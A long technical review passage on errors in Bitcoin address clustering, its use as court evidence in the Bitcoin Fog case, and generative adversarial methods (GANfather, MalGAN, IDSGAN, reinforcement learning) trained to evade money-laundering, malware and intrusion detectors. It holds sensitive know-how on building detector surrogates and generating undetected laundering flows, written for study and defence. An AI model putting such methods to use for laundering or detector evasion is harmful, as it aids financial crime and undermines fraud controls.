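These rates probably overstate how well the method works on careful users. The test data contain only payments whose change address later appeared in a co-spend, so they over-represent people who combine and reuse addresses. Among the test transactions, 38.9% had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the two-output transactions whose change was still unknown. The labels also come from co-spending, so they inherit its errors, although Möser and Narayanan removed the CoinJoins they could detect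 and the Mt. Gox cluster.

Even a very low error rate can be too high when one error merges two clusters. Möser and Narayanan applied the classifier to about 310 million transactions and accepted an output as change only if the estimated probability was at least 99%. At that threshold, the false positive rate on the test data was 0.044%, which would mean roughly 130,000 wrong merges if the rate held for the whole ledger. This produced one cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which contained 113 of the 273 exchanges, gambling sites and other services the researchers had labels for. An older heuristic, which treats any address used only once as change, put 177 of them in one cluster.

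Möser and Narayanan prevented most of this with a constraint. If the classifier is almost certain that an output is a payment, the payer and the payee must be different parties, and the algorithm may not merge their clusters later. For example, two exchanges whose customers often pay one another would stay apart even if the classifier mistook one of those payments for change. The constraint blocked 413,608 merges, and only seven mergers of labelled services remained. Accepting a false positive rate of 1% raised that number to 60, so the cut-off still matters. The constraint can also block correct merges.

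Grouping addresses by co-spending alone, without change addresses, can also miss money. Adding change addresses raised the estimated flow from 15 darknet markets to exchanges by 13.8%, from about 824,000 to 937,000 bitcoin.

### Leaving out CoinJoins and splitting bad clusters

The simplest fix for co-spending errors is to detect CoinJoins and ignore them when merging addresses. Open-source CoinJoin programs build transactions in recognisable ways, so this catches many of them. Fröwis and colleagues cite a 2018 study whose detection rule, according to its authors, catches every known kind of CoinJoin, and they argue that police should always apply such a rule. Möser and Narayanan applied one but warn that some errors can remain. A rule written for known designs may also miss new ones, and it does not prevent accidents like Mt. Gox.

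A newer approach looks for signs of a wrong merge inside each cluster. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, begin with the clusters that the usual heuristics produce. They train a graph neural network to give each address a position, so that addresses in the same cluster end up close together and others far apart. For an address $x$, another address $x^+$ from its cluster, and $p$ addresses $x_i^-$ from other clusters, the network tries to minimise the average of

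$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{p}e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two positions and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is near 1 when $x$ is much more similar to its own cluster-mate than to the outsiders.

The method trains a network on the same clusters it is meant to correct. This can work because the network's only inputs are each address's features and surroundings, so it learns what clusters usually look like, and a bad cluster should fit that pattern poorly. Within each cluster, the method then merges addresses step by step, starting with the closest, and keeps two parts as separate clusters if they are further apart than a threshold. Because it only splits existing clusters, it can remove false links but never add missing ones.

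Schnoering and colleagues tested this on transactions that involved at least two addresses with known owners, mostly services. They checked pairs of these addresses.

| Pair of addresses | Heuristics | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner, same cluster | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Different owners, same cluster (false merge) | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| Same owner, different clusters (missed link) | 15.8% | 25.5% |
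| Different owners, different clusters | 18.9% | 32.8% |

False merges fell by more than half. The share of wrong pairs among those in the same cluster fell from 35% to 21%, but the share of true links that the clusters captured also fell, from 73% to 56%. An investigator looking for leads might prefer the original clusters, whereas a prosecutor should worry more about the false merges. The 22.7% is not an estimate for Bitcoin as a whole, because the sample contains only transactions in which several labelled addresses appear together. Schnoering and colleagues also rebuilt Möser and Narayanan's method and found that it left 22.4% false merges on the same test.

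CoinJoins were harder. The researchers tested the methods on 500 of them, 100 from each of five protocols. The methods should have kept the input addresses apart in every case. Heuristics with no CoinJoin safeguard never did, and the splitting method kept 14% of the pairs apart because the network relies on homophily. Addresses in the same CoinJoin are close neighbours in the graph, so the network gives them similar positions even though they belong to different people.

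Schnoering and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that penalises similar positions for addresses that enter the same CoinJoin. They trained the network with 1,000 further CoinJoins, and the share of pairs kept apart rose from 14% to 51.5%. The best variant, which grouped addresses from scratch instead of splitting existing clusters, reached 63.4%. It still got more than a third of the pairs wrong, so ignoring a CoinJoin is clearly better when a detection rule can recognise it. The network would be most valuable for joint transactions that no rule recognises, but the experiment didn't test it on those, since all its CoinJoins came from protocols that the researchers already knew how to detect.

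### Clusters as evidence in court

A false merge distorts statistics in a research dataset, and in a criminal case it can attribute someone else's crimes to the accused. Fröwis and colleagues examined what courts in several countries require of digital evidence. European data protection law, for example, requires police to distinguish facts from estimates, and a cluster is an estimate. They also point out that a cluster may contain different addresses a month later because the ledger has grown. An investigator should therefore record the latest block of the ledger, the software version and a digital fingerprint of the address list so that another expert can reproduce the result.

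A second expert using the same software would reproduce the same false merge, so reproducing a cluster doesn't show that it is correct. To judge whether it is, courts need error rates, but Fröwis and colleagues note that there is no standard set of wallets with known owners on which to measure them. They contrast this with DNA testing.

The best-known test in a US court is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that took in customers' bitcoin and paid out other bitcoin to hide where the money came from. According to The Rage, the government put the total at nearly $336 million, of which $78 million had links to darknet markets. Part of its case relied on Chainalysis Reactor, a program that uses co-spending and other techniques to connect addresses to one entity.

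The defence's expert, Jonelle Still, who worked for the rival firm CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies (Fortune, 2024). Sterlingov's lawyer called Chainalysis's Reactor software "junk science". Judge Randolph Moss held several hearings under the Daubert standard, which US federal courts use to decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. On 29 February 2024 he admitted the testimony of an FBI expert and a Chainalysis expert who relied on Reactor. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) adds that Moss did not regard Reactor as the sole basis of the prosecution's case, which also included materials found in Sterlingov's possession, forum posts, analyses of IP addresses and traditional tracing of payments.

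Moss also had to consider how much of the method to reveal. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes his reasoning. The general idea of co-spending is public, and he traced it to Nakamoto's original paper. But Chainalysis also used supplementary heuristics with exact time windows for particular services, and Moss considered these sensitive because of a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic, in which people who know the rule change their behaviour to avoid it. Banks keep their alert rules secret for the same reason. However, independent researchers can't measure the error rates of rules they can't see.

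In March 2024 a jury found Sterlingov guilty on all counts, and he received a sentence of 12.5 years. The appeal hearing in May 2026 was mainly about whether Washington was the right place for the trial. The federal appeals court there upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026. Keely (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable.

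The case makes it more likely that other US courts will admit clusters, at least alongside other evidence. It doesn't show how often clusters are wrong. Admitting an expert only lets the jury hear the testimony, and this jury could have convicted on the combined evidence even if it doubted some of the clusters. A case that depended on one cluster with a CoinJoin in its history would be a much harder test.

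### Why there seems to be no GAN against co-spending

There appears to be no published experiment in which a GAN learns to evade co-spending clustering, probably because a generator would have very little to learn. A bank's detector may combine hundreds of features, and an attacker has to discover which changes lower the score. Co-spending clustering relies on the single assumption that one owner controls all the inputs to a transaction, and an attacker can break it with a joint transaction, without training a model. The rule also has no score that a generator could lower gradually, because two addresses either appear as inputs to the same transaction or don't. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model either, since the rule and the ledger are both public.

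Newer methods give a learned attacker more information to train on. Möser and Narayanan's random forest outputs a probability, and Schnoering and colleagues' network outputs distances, so a generator could in principle be trained against either. Both teams tested their methods on past transactions, which doesn't show how well the methods would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

Existing GANs for Bitcoin data help investigators. In *Attacking Bitcoin Anonymity* (2022), Zola and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise what kind of entity is behind a group of addresses, such as an exchange, a gambling site or a mixer. Some kinds, including those most closely tied to crime, are much rarer than others in the labelled data, so the researchers used GANs to generate more examples of them before training.

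## How a generator is trained against a detector

A generator can learn much more from a bank's detector than from the co-spending heuristic. Pereira and colleagues designed GANfather to train a generator to produce transactions that move a lot of money, look like ordinary activity, and set off no alerts.

### Three goals in one loss

A neural network learns by changing its parameters to lower a number called the loss. The loss of the GANfather generator is

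$$L(G)=\alpha L_{\text{obj}}+\beta L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma L_{\text{alert}}$$

The aim term, $L_{\text{obj}}$, falls as the generated activity serves the criminal better. The realism term, $L_{\text{GAN}}$, falls as the discriminator finds the activity harder to tell from real records. The alert term, $L_{\text{alert}}$, falls as the activity triggers fewer of the bank's rules. How much each goal counts depends only on the ratios between the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

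For money laundering, the aim term is minus the average of $\sqrt{\text{money in}\times\text{money out}}$ over the generated accounts. An account that receives 10,000 dollars and passes on 9,000 scores about 9,487, while one that keeps everything scores 0. The formula therefore rewards accounts that move large sums and keep little, as mules do. Some honest accounts also do this, such as one a firm uses only to pay wages.

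None of the terms is much use alone. With only the aim term, the generator would learn to send the largest sums it could, which almost any detector would flag. With only the realism term, it would train as in an ordinary GAN and reproduce the bank's mostly legitimate records. With only the alert term, it could avoid alerts by making no payments.

Without the aim term, the generator produces payments that pass the rules but launder nothing. Without the realism term, it can exploit any gap in the rules with payments that no customer would make, which a simple anomaly score might catch. Without the alert term, it may produce schemes that the bank already detects. Pereira and colleagues make the alert term optional for cases with no existing detector.

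They did not publish a comparison with each term removed in turn, but a similar test exists for images. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator called AdvGAN to alter images so that a classifier mislabels them. Its loss also has three terms, which reward fooling the classifier, looking real and keeping the change small. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the realism term. It needs no separate aim term because a slight alteration doesn't change which digit the image shows.

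### Where the aim and the realism balance

The aim term pushes generated activity away from the real data, and the realism term pulls it back. Pereira and colleagues analyse this with a toy model that has one feature and no alert term. Honest activity follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_d$, generated activity follows one with mean $\mu_g$, and the criminal wants $\mu_g$ to be as large as possible. With $\beta=1-\alpha$, the loss is

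$$L(G)=(1-\alpha)\big(2\,\mathrm{JSD}-\ln 4\big)-\alpha\mu_g$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. According to their derivation, the pull back towards the real data grows in proportion to the distance, as it would with a spring. The two forces then balance at

$$\mu^*=\mu_d+k\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $k$ is twice the sum of the two variances. If the honest mean is 10 and both variances are 1, then $k=4$, and $\alpha=0.2$ puts the generated mean at 11. There is a balance point for every $\alpha$ below 1.

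This derivation contains a mistake. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. Pereira and colleagues treat this mixture as a normal distribution whose variance is the sum of the two variances, but that is the variance of the sum of one real and one generated value. A mixture of two normal distributions is normal only if they are identical. The resulting formula gives a divergence of about 0.097 for identical distributions, when it should give 0, and it grows without limit, although the exact divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

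With unit variances and means a distance $\delta$ apart, the exact slope is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{JSD}}{d\mu_g}=\frac{\delta}{2}\int\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\,dx$$

The integral shrinks as the two distributions stop overlapping. The slope therefore peaks at about 0.234, when the means are about 1.6 apart, and then falls towards zero. Balance requires a slope of $\alpha/(2(1-\alpha))$.

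| $\alpha$ | Slope needed | Balance point in the paper | Exact balance point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 11 | 10.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.214 | 11.71 | 11.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | none |

When $\alpha$ is above about 0.32, as at $\alpha=0.5$, the realism term is never strong enough to stop the generated mean from rising indefinitely. At $\alpha=0.2$, the mean settles at the balance point only if it starts below about 13.3. Above that, the realism term is too weak to pull it back, and the mean keeps rising. The paper is right that any positive $\alpha$ moves generated activity away from the real data, but $\alpha$ does not control the distance as the paper's formula suggests.

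The experiments use a different realism term anyway, the one from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For two normals with the same variance it is simply the distance between their means, so the toy loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,|\mu_g-\mu_d|-\alpha\mu_g$$

Raising the generated mean by 1 now worsens the objective by $1-\alpha$ and improves it by $\alpha$, however far the mean has already moved. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the generated mean stays at 10. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the mean rises without limit, and at 0.5 every mean from 10 upwards is equally good. No value of $\alpha$ therefore singles out a moderate disguise.

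Real training is less extreme for several reasons. Pereira and colleagues assume that an alert term limits how far the generated activity can move, and a network may be unable to output unlimited sums. The discriminator only approximates the Wasserstein distance, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is not guaranteed to find the exact value. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the weights have to be found by trial and error.

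### Why the discriminator can be right every time

GANfather rewards its generator for differing from the real data, so the discriminator doesn't have to end up guessing, as it would in an ordinary GAN. Suppose the toy discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated samples. Its best possible accuracy is 50% if the means are equal, 61% if they are 0.54 apart, and 98% if they are 4 apart. Small differences also add up over many features, so with 50 independent features whose means each differ by 0.54, the best accuracy is about 97%. A week of payments has many features, so a discriminator may learn to separate real and generated weeks perfectly.

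A discriminator that is always right would normally stop a GAN from learning. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that if the real and generated data don't overlap, the best discriminator is perfect and its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the generator gets no indication of which changes would make its output more realistic. With the Wasserstein distance, the generator can keep learning from such a discriminator. If all the real data sit at one point and all the generated data at another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$ however far apart the points are, while the Wasserstein distance equals the gap between them.

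However, the discriminator may recognize generated data by a trivial feature, such as an unusual number of payments, and would then be a poor detector of real laundering.

Pereira and colleagues also consider the objection that, if the criminal's aim can be written as a formula, the bank could use that formula as its detector. They reply that a launderer's aim often spans several banks, while each detector has data from only one. Their generator can produce a scheme that runs through several fictitious banks, with the discriminator receiving only one bank's part at a time. This answers the objection well for such schemes, but less well for the laundering formula above, because a bank can easily compute how much money enters and leaves each of its own accounts.

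### Rules and clusters have no slope

The generator needs a gradient from the existing detector, and most alert rules don't provide one. Suppose a rule flags any account that makes more than 20 payments in a week. Cutting an account's payments from 40 to 30 doesn't change the result, so the generator gets no signal that the change was in the right direction. Clustering has the same problem, because most small changes to an account's payments leave it in the same cluster.

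The usual solution is to replace the detector with a surrogate that gives a graded score. Pereira and colleagues built a neural network by hand, choosing weights to reproduce the logic of their five rules. One way to do this is to replace each sharp cut-off with a steep S-shaped curve, so that 30 payments score slightly lower than 40.

A bank can do this with its own rules, but a launderer who doesn't know them has to train a surrogate on the detector's decisions. A surrogate trained only once can become inaccurate, because the generator soon produces cases unlike any in the surrogate's training data. Xiao and colleagues compared a fixed surrogate with one that they kept updating by sending newly altered images to the target classifier. Against one model trained on small photographs, attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time with the fixed surrogate and 78.5% with the updated one.

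Updating a surrogate is much harder in fraud, where every query is a real payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on card fraud detection, notes that fraudsters can also rarely get labelled transactions to train on.

### Payments have to be possible

GANfather represents activity as a table with one cell for each sender, receiver and time window, containing the total amount sent. Most cells in real data are empty. Because a neural network naturally outputs continuous values, a simple one would tend to put a tiny payment in nearly every cell, which a discriminator could easily detect. The generator therefore has two branches, one for the amount and one for the probability that a payment takes place. It draws at random from these probabilities and keeps only the amounts for the payments drawn.

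Categories, such as the type of merchant, cause a related problem. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a number can change by a tiny amount, but any switch between categories counts as the same large jump under the usual distance measure. An attack that limits its distance from the original record will therefore either hardly change the categories or allow very large changes to the numbers.

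Some features are also outside the fraudster's control, such as the age of a stolen card's account. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Cartella and colleagues that accounts for such fixed features in fraud detection. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes two other attacks that handle constraints. CAPGD turns each constraint into a differentiable penalty and adds it to the loss, while MOEVA searches for small changes that fool the model and satisfy the constraints. A penalty only discourages violations, so the final records still have to be checked to make sure they are possible.

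### MalGAN and IDSGAN

Attacks of this kind began in computer security, where researchers faced the same obstacles. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which disguises malware. Hu and Tan described each program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program uses a particular system function. The generator takes the features of a real piece of malware and random numbers, and outputs extra functions to add. It never removes any, because that might break the malware.

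In each training step, the generator first disguises a batch of malware. The black-box detector then labels this batch and a batch of harmless programs, and a surrogate model learns to reproduce those labels. Finally, training updates the generator's parameters so that the surrogate scores the malware as less likely to be malicious. The final features must be 0 or 1, but rounding has no useful gradient, so the generator trains on the unrounded values.

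MalGAN is not a GAN in the strict sense, because its second network learns which programs the detector flags, not how to tell generated programs from real ones. Of the terms in the GANfather loss, MalGAN has only the alert term. The original malware takes the place of the aim term, and there is no realism term. Hu and Tan consider it an advantage that the generator can move its output far from the detector's training data. An anomaly detector might flag such output, but they tested only classifiers.

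In experiments with about 180,000 programs, six types of classifier detected 92–96% of the original malware in the test set but at most 0.2% of the disguised versions. When MalGAN and the detector had separate training data, the classifiers detected at most 2.1% of the disguised versions. Hu and Tan then retrained one detector on the disguised malware, and it caught all of it. But after they retrained MalGAN, the detector caught none, and ten further rounds had the same outcome.

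The attack is less worrying for banks because it depends on unlimited access to the detector. A malware author can get a copy of the antivirus program and test files on it at home, but a fraudster doesn't have that kind of access to a bank's detector. The experiment also changed lists of features, which is easier than rebuilding working programs.

Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, applied the same idea to intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in network traffic. They used a well-known set of connection records with 41 features each. For each type of attack, they prevented the generator from changing the features the attack needs to work. The network they call a discriminator is trained in the Wasserstein style but, as in MalGAN, learns to imitate the detector.

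Seven detectors originally caught 73–85% of the denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic. After IDSGAN altered the records, none caught more than 1.6%. Lin and colleagues got similar results on two rarer types of attack, but the detectors had originally caught less than 13% of those.

The results were much weaker when the generator could change fewer features. With some of the optional features fixed as well, a nearest-neighbour detector, which judges each record by the most similar known ones, still caught 71% of the denial-of-service attacks, but a naive Bayes detector caught only 0.6%. The success of such an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can change, and a fraudster can't change most of what a bank records about a customer. Later malware generators such as *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) still train a surrogate on the black-box detector's labels.

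### Noise, bad examples and latent spaces

MalGAN, IDSGAN, AdvGAN and a published generator of fake trading orders all modify existing examples. This makes it easier to keep the activity useful to the criminal, because the original already works. However, this approach needs examples of the crime, which are scarce in money laundering, and it mostly produces variations on known schemes.

GANfather generates activity from random noise and needs no examples of laundering. A single set of random numbers can produce a whole group of coordinated accounts, and the generator may find schemes that nobody has thought of. But without examples, the objective function alone has to describe laundering well enough. The method also assumes that most of the bank's unlabelled records are legitimate, because it uses them as the standard of normal behaviour.

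A third design uses a latent space, a compressed map of the data in which nearby points correspond to similar records. He and colleagues build the map with a variational autoencoder, which can turn any point on the map back into a record. To disguise a record, they find its point on the map and move it slightly until the classifier misclassifies the decoded record. A published generator of fake journal entries also uses a latent space.

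He and colleagues measured how often an altered record both fooled the classifier and remained statistically normal. On census data, a standard attack that changes the features directly fooled a neural network 95.8% of the time, but 78.2% of its altered records were outliers. The latent-space attack fooled the network 51% of the time, but only 16.5% of its records were outliers. As a result, 42.6% of its records met both conditions, compared with 20.8% for the direct attack.

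The advantage disappeared on the dataset most like a bank's, which records the credit risk of 1,000 people. The latent-space attack succeeded on both counts for 9.4% of records, compared with 70.4% for another direct attack. He and colleagues attribute the low rate to having too few records to train a good autoencoder. Their test for outliers may also favour their method, because it measures distances in the autoencoder's latent space. Another disadvantage for a fraudster is that one small move in that space can change many features at once, including some the fraudster can't control.

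They chose an autoencoder partly because a GAN handled categorical data poorly. On the census data, the GAN reproduced 11.6% of the categorical entries correctly, compared with 98.6% for the autoencoder. This comparison is a little unfair, because the GAN's training doesn't require it to reproduce individual records.

### Reinforcement learning, transformers and diffusion models

MalGAN's training was unstable, as GAN training often is, and the detection rate kept fluctuating even after it had fallen almost to zero. More recent attacks often use other methods.

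Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. It doesn't need a gradient, so it can work with a detector that only accepts or blocks transactions. Lunghi and colleagues' FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning without a surrogate or a starting example, but it has to attempt many transactions.

In *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits existing laundering schemes by adding, merging or splitting accounts and adjusting payments, and a trained detector scores the edited schemes. The researchers built this to make harder test data for laundering detectors and tried it on simulated transactions. They report average precision, a metric closely related to PR-AUC.

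| Edits to the laundering schemes | GNN | XGBoost (decision trees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| By a language model without feedback | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| By an agent trained on the detector's scores | 0.512 | 0.328 |

The language model's unguided edits made the schemes easier for XGBoost to find, but training on a detector's scores made them harder for both XGBoost and the GNN to find. In another run, the agent trained against a detector built from decision trees, and its edits reduced the GNN's score to 0.430. An attacker may therefore not need to train against the same type of detector as the target.

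Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can generate several related items together. The MonTi attack on graph neural networks uses one to generate a group of fake accounts and their links. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data step by step, which lets them turn pure noise into realistic samples. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists uses for diffusion models in both attack and defense, including generating attacks, cleaning disguised inputs before a detector scores them, and supplying examples for adversarial training.

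A diffusion model can also help keep disguised records valid. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate between changing a record to fool a classifier and making it more realistic with a diffusion model. After each denoising step, they move the record slightly in the direction that most reduces constraint violations, such as columns that don't add up to a required total. This works for complicated constraints as long as they are differentiable. It can fail if the record starts too far from the real data, because it may settle on a poor solution, so heavily disguised records may be the hardest to repair.

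## Generated money flows tested against bank alert rules

Pereira and colleagues tested GANfather on real bank transactions, which few researchers can get. The dataset contained about 200,000 transactions among 100,000 accounts over 10 months, and some accounts were labelled as suspected of money laundering. The alert rules covered five scenarios, including sudden changes in an account's behaviour and money that passes through an account quickly. The researchers wanted to know how much money a generator could move without triggering the rules, and whether a model trained on the generated laundering could then detect real laundering.

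### Up to $350,000 without an alert

Each generated case had up to five accounts at the bank, plus outside accounts that paid money in or received it. Experts had told the researchers that up to 95% of laundering investigations involve no more than five accounts. The researchers trained many generators, with different weights on realism and on avoiding alerts. The generated cases moved up to $350,000 without setting off the rules, while real cases in the same data moved at most about $9,000. The individual generated payments were about as large as real ones, but there were far more of them.

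The generated accounts stood out because almost all the real accounts had very little activity. Each transaction involves two accounts, so the average account took part in only four transactions in 10 months. If the $350,000 was spread evenly over five accounts and the whole period, each account handled $7,000 a month, which would be normal for a small shop.

This also made the generated cases easy for the discriminators to detect. Most discriminators separated real from generated cases with 100% accuracy, even when the generated cases came from generators they had not trained with. Counting the payments would probably have been enough. In a bank with many busy current accounts, a generator could hide larger sums and a discriminator would need to learn something subtler than a count, so neither the $350,000 nor the 100% accuracy is much of a guide to results at such a bank.

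### Looking for real suspicious accounts

A harder test used 5,000 real accounts, 184 of them labelled suspicious. The researchers trained a new model, built like the discriminator, on cases from several generators. They labelled every generated case as laundering and every real account in the training data as honest, so the model never saw a labelled real example of laundering. They then set its cut-off to raise as many alerts as the rules. The paper gives the counts for the two detectors combined, and the counts for each one alone can be calculated from the percentages it reports.

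| Detector | Alerts | Suspicious accounts found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 69 | 25 | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| Model trained on generated laundering | 69 | 34 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Alert from either | 128 | 54 | 29.3% | 42.2% |

Of the 69 accounts the model picked, 34 were suspicious, whereas a random pick would have found two or three. That is a strong result for a model trained without labelled examples of laundering.

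The evidence that the model beats the rules is much weaker. Both detectors found 5 of the suspicious accounts, the model alone found 29, and the rules alone found 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in four. An experiment with several times as many suspicious accounts could settle the question.

Pereira and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the alert term in the generator's loss, which pushed the generator towards laundering that the rules miss. The counts don't clearly support this. Two unrelated detectors that found 25 and 34 of the 184 accounts would have about 4.6 in common by chance, close to the 5 in the experiment. A model that had specialised in laundering that the rules miss should have fewer in common with them. The paper lacks the right comparison, a model trained on cases from a generator without the alert term.

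Even so, an unrelated detector is worth having. The model added 59 alerts to those from the rules, and 29 of them were correct. But the bank would have to investigate nearly twice as many accounts, and the paper doesn't report how the model would do alone if it raised all 128 alerts. Together, the rules and the model still missed 130 of the 184 suspicious accounts.

The precision figures also depend on the sample, in which 3.7% of accounts were suspicious. If only one account in a thousand were suspicious and each detector kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be about 1.5% for the rules and 2.5% for the model. The labels are also uncertain, because they mark suspected rather than proven laundering. Both detectors flagged five accounts not labelled suspicious, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. Some of these accounts may belong to launderers whom nobody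 had investigated.

Nobody outside the project can repeat the test, because the transactions are confidential. Pereira and colleagues say that the method still needs a trial in a working system. It can only look for laundering whose aim somebody has written as a formula. The formula used here rewards accounts that pass on what they receive, so the generator would not produce laundering that uses accounts in other ways, and the model would not learn to find it.

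### How much the attack depends on knowing the rules

The generator trained against a network that copied the rules, so it had a white-box attacker's knowledge. *A machine learning approach to money laundering detection inspired by GANs* (Pereira, 2021), the master's thesis from which GANfather grew, can be used to estimate how much this helped. The thesis has the same first author and apparently the same bank data, so it isn't independent evidence, but it reports several experiments that the later paper leaves out. It used seven alert scenarios instead of GANfather's five.

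Pereira tried three ways of building a network that copies the rules. One network learned everything from the rules' decisions on 20,000 accounts. Another started with the summaries of account activity that the rules use and learned only how to combine them. Pereira set every weight in the third by hand, based on the rules.

| Copy of the rules | Share of the rules' alerts that it reproduced | Share of its own alerts that matched the rules |
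|---|---|---|
| Learned from decisions only | 47% | 50% |
| Given the account summaries | 90% | 70% |
| Built by hand from the rules | 99.9% | 100% |

An outsider's position would be closest to the top row, but without the 20,000 labelled accounts. A generator trained against the copy in that row would get no training signal from about half of the alerts it caused. Pereira trained generators only against the hand-built copy, so nobody knows how much money they would have moved with a worse one. The jump from 47% to 90% is probably the most practical finding for a bank, because it suggests that the choice of account summaries is worth keeping secret along with the cut-offs.

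The thesis also shows that a generator described as "undetected" can still set off alerts. Pereira accepted a generator if more than half of its cases set off no rule, and 36% of the best generator's cases still set off at least one alert. A later experiment required fewer than one alert per case on average, and 101 of 108 training runs met that standard. A single alert can be enough to start an investigation. The 2023 paper doesn't report what share of GANfather's cases set off an alert.

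### Generator and discriminator taking turns

Pereira first trained the generator and the discriminator separately, in alternating rounds, which makes it possible to see how much each one's training worsened the other's performance.

The first generator was trained only to move money and avoid the rules. It moved about $885,000 per case on average, but a discriminator trained on its output separated real from generated cases completely. Pereira then froze this discriminator and trained the generator further, adding the goal of fooling it. The retrained generator succeeded, with an average score below the lowest cut-off that had separated the two kinds of data, but it moved only about $387,000 per case and still set off the rules about a third of the time. When Pereira trained the discriminator on the new cases, it soon separated them from the real ones again.

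A second detector cut the amount laundered by more than half, even though the generator knew about it and could train against it. How much an attacker can still launder may be a better measure of a detector than whether the attacker can get past it, because an attacker with enough knowledge usually can. The thesis stops after these rounds, so it doesn't show whether the amount would have kept falling.

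Pereira also trained the two networks together, as in an ordinary GAN, and removed parts of the generator's loss. Both the goal of moving money and the copy of the alert rules were necessary, at least on these data. Without the goal of moving money, the generated amounts fell back towards those in the real data. Without the copy of the rules, the generator made a payment between every possible pair of accounts every day and set off many more alerts.

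Pereira concedes that the real and generated data were quite different and easy to tell apart. The generated cases had far more transactions than real ones in every version. However, the discriminator that did best against other generators' cases had trained with a generator whose money flows were only slightly larger than the real ones. Pereira suggests that training on cases close to the boundary may have helped it, and proposes testing different degrees of realism.

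Pereira and colleagues ran a second GANfather experiment, on a film recommendation system, that shows more clearly how a discriminator can overfit to one generator. They trained a generator to create fake users whose ratings would make the system recommend a chosen film. Adding 30 fake users to 6,040 real ones put the film in the top ten recommendations of 225 real users, compared with one real user for the best of four hand-made attacks. Most discriminators then scored only about 0.75 (area under the ROC curve) on fake users from a mixture of generators, while a discriminator retrained on such a mixture scored above 0.99. A bank that trains a detector on generated fraud should therefore probably use many generators, as the researchers did for the model in the laundering test.

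### Laundering patterns changed by hand

In Östman and colleagues' work, anti-money-laundering experts named criminals' changing strategies as one of seven main challenges of transaction monitoring. A simple way to test how a detector copes with new behaviour without a generator is to train the detector, change the laundering, and see what it still finds.

Clark (2025), in *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested two graph neural networks on altered laundering patterns without using a GAN or any other learned attacker. The data were 5 million simulated transactions from the AMLWorld dataset, of which 5,100 were laundering. After training the networks, Clark changed the laundering in the test data at random by adding intermediate accounts, merging accounts or splitting them. The source and destination of the money stayed roughly the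 same. The networks did not train on the changed patterns.

Clark mainly reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. When Clark added intermediaries and then split some of the accounts, one network's score fell from 73% to 57% and the other's from 76% to 62%. Splitting accounts alone had little effect on one network and seemed to help the other, whose results are in the table.

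| Change to the laundering | Laundering transactions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 71.4% | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Intermediaries added, then accounts split | +159% | 42.7% | 83.5% | 56.5% |
| Accounts merged (heaviest setting) | −52% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| Accounts split (heaviest setting) | +181% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 79.2% |

Splitting almost tripled the number of laundering transactions, while the number of honest ones stayed the same. This is a simpler explanation for the higher precision than Clark's suggestion that splitting gave each account more neighbours, and so gave the network more information. If the network made the same number of false alarms as before and recall was 71.0%, precision would rise to 89.5%, and Clark measured 89.6%. Recall hardly changed, so the network didn't get better at finding laundering.

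The same effect exaggerates the harm from merging, which halved the number of laundering transactions and so automatically lowered precision. Recall is a better measure here. Merging and the combined change lowered it by similar amounts, and with either one the network missed more than half of the laundering transactions, up from under a third.

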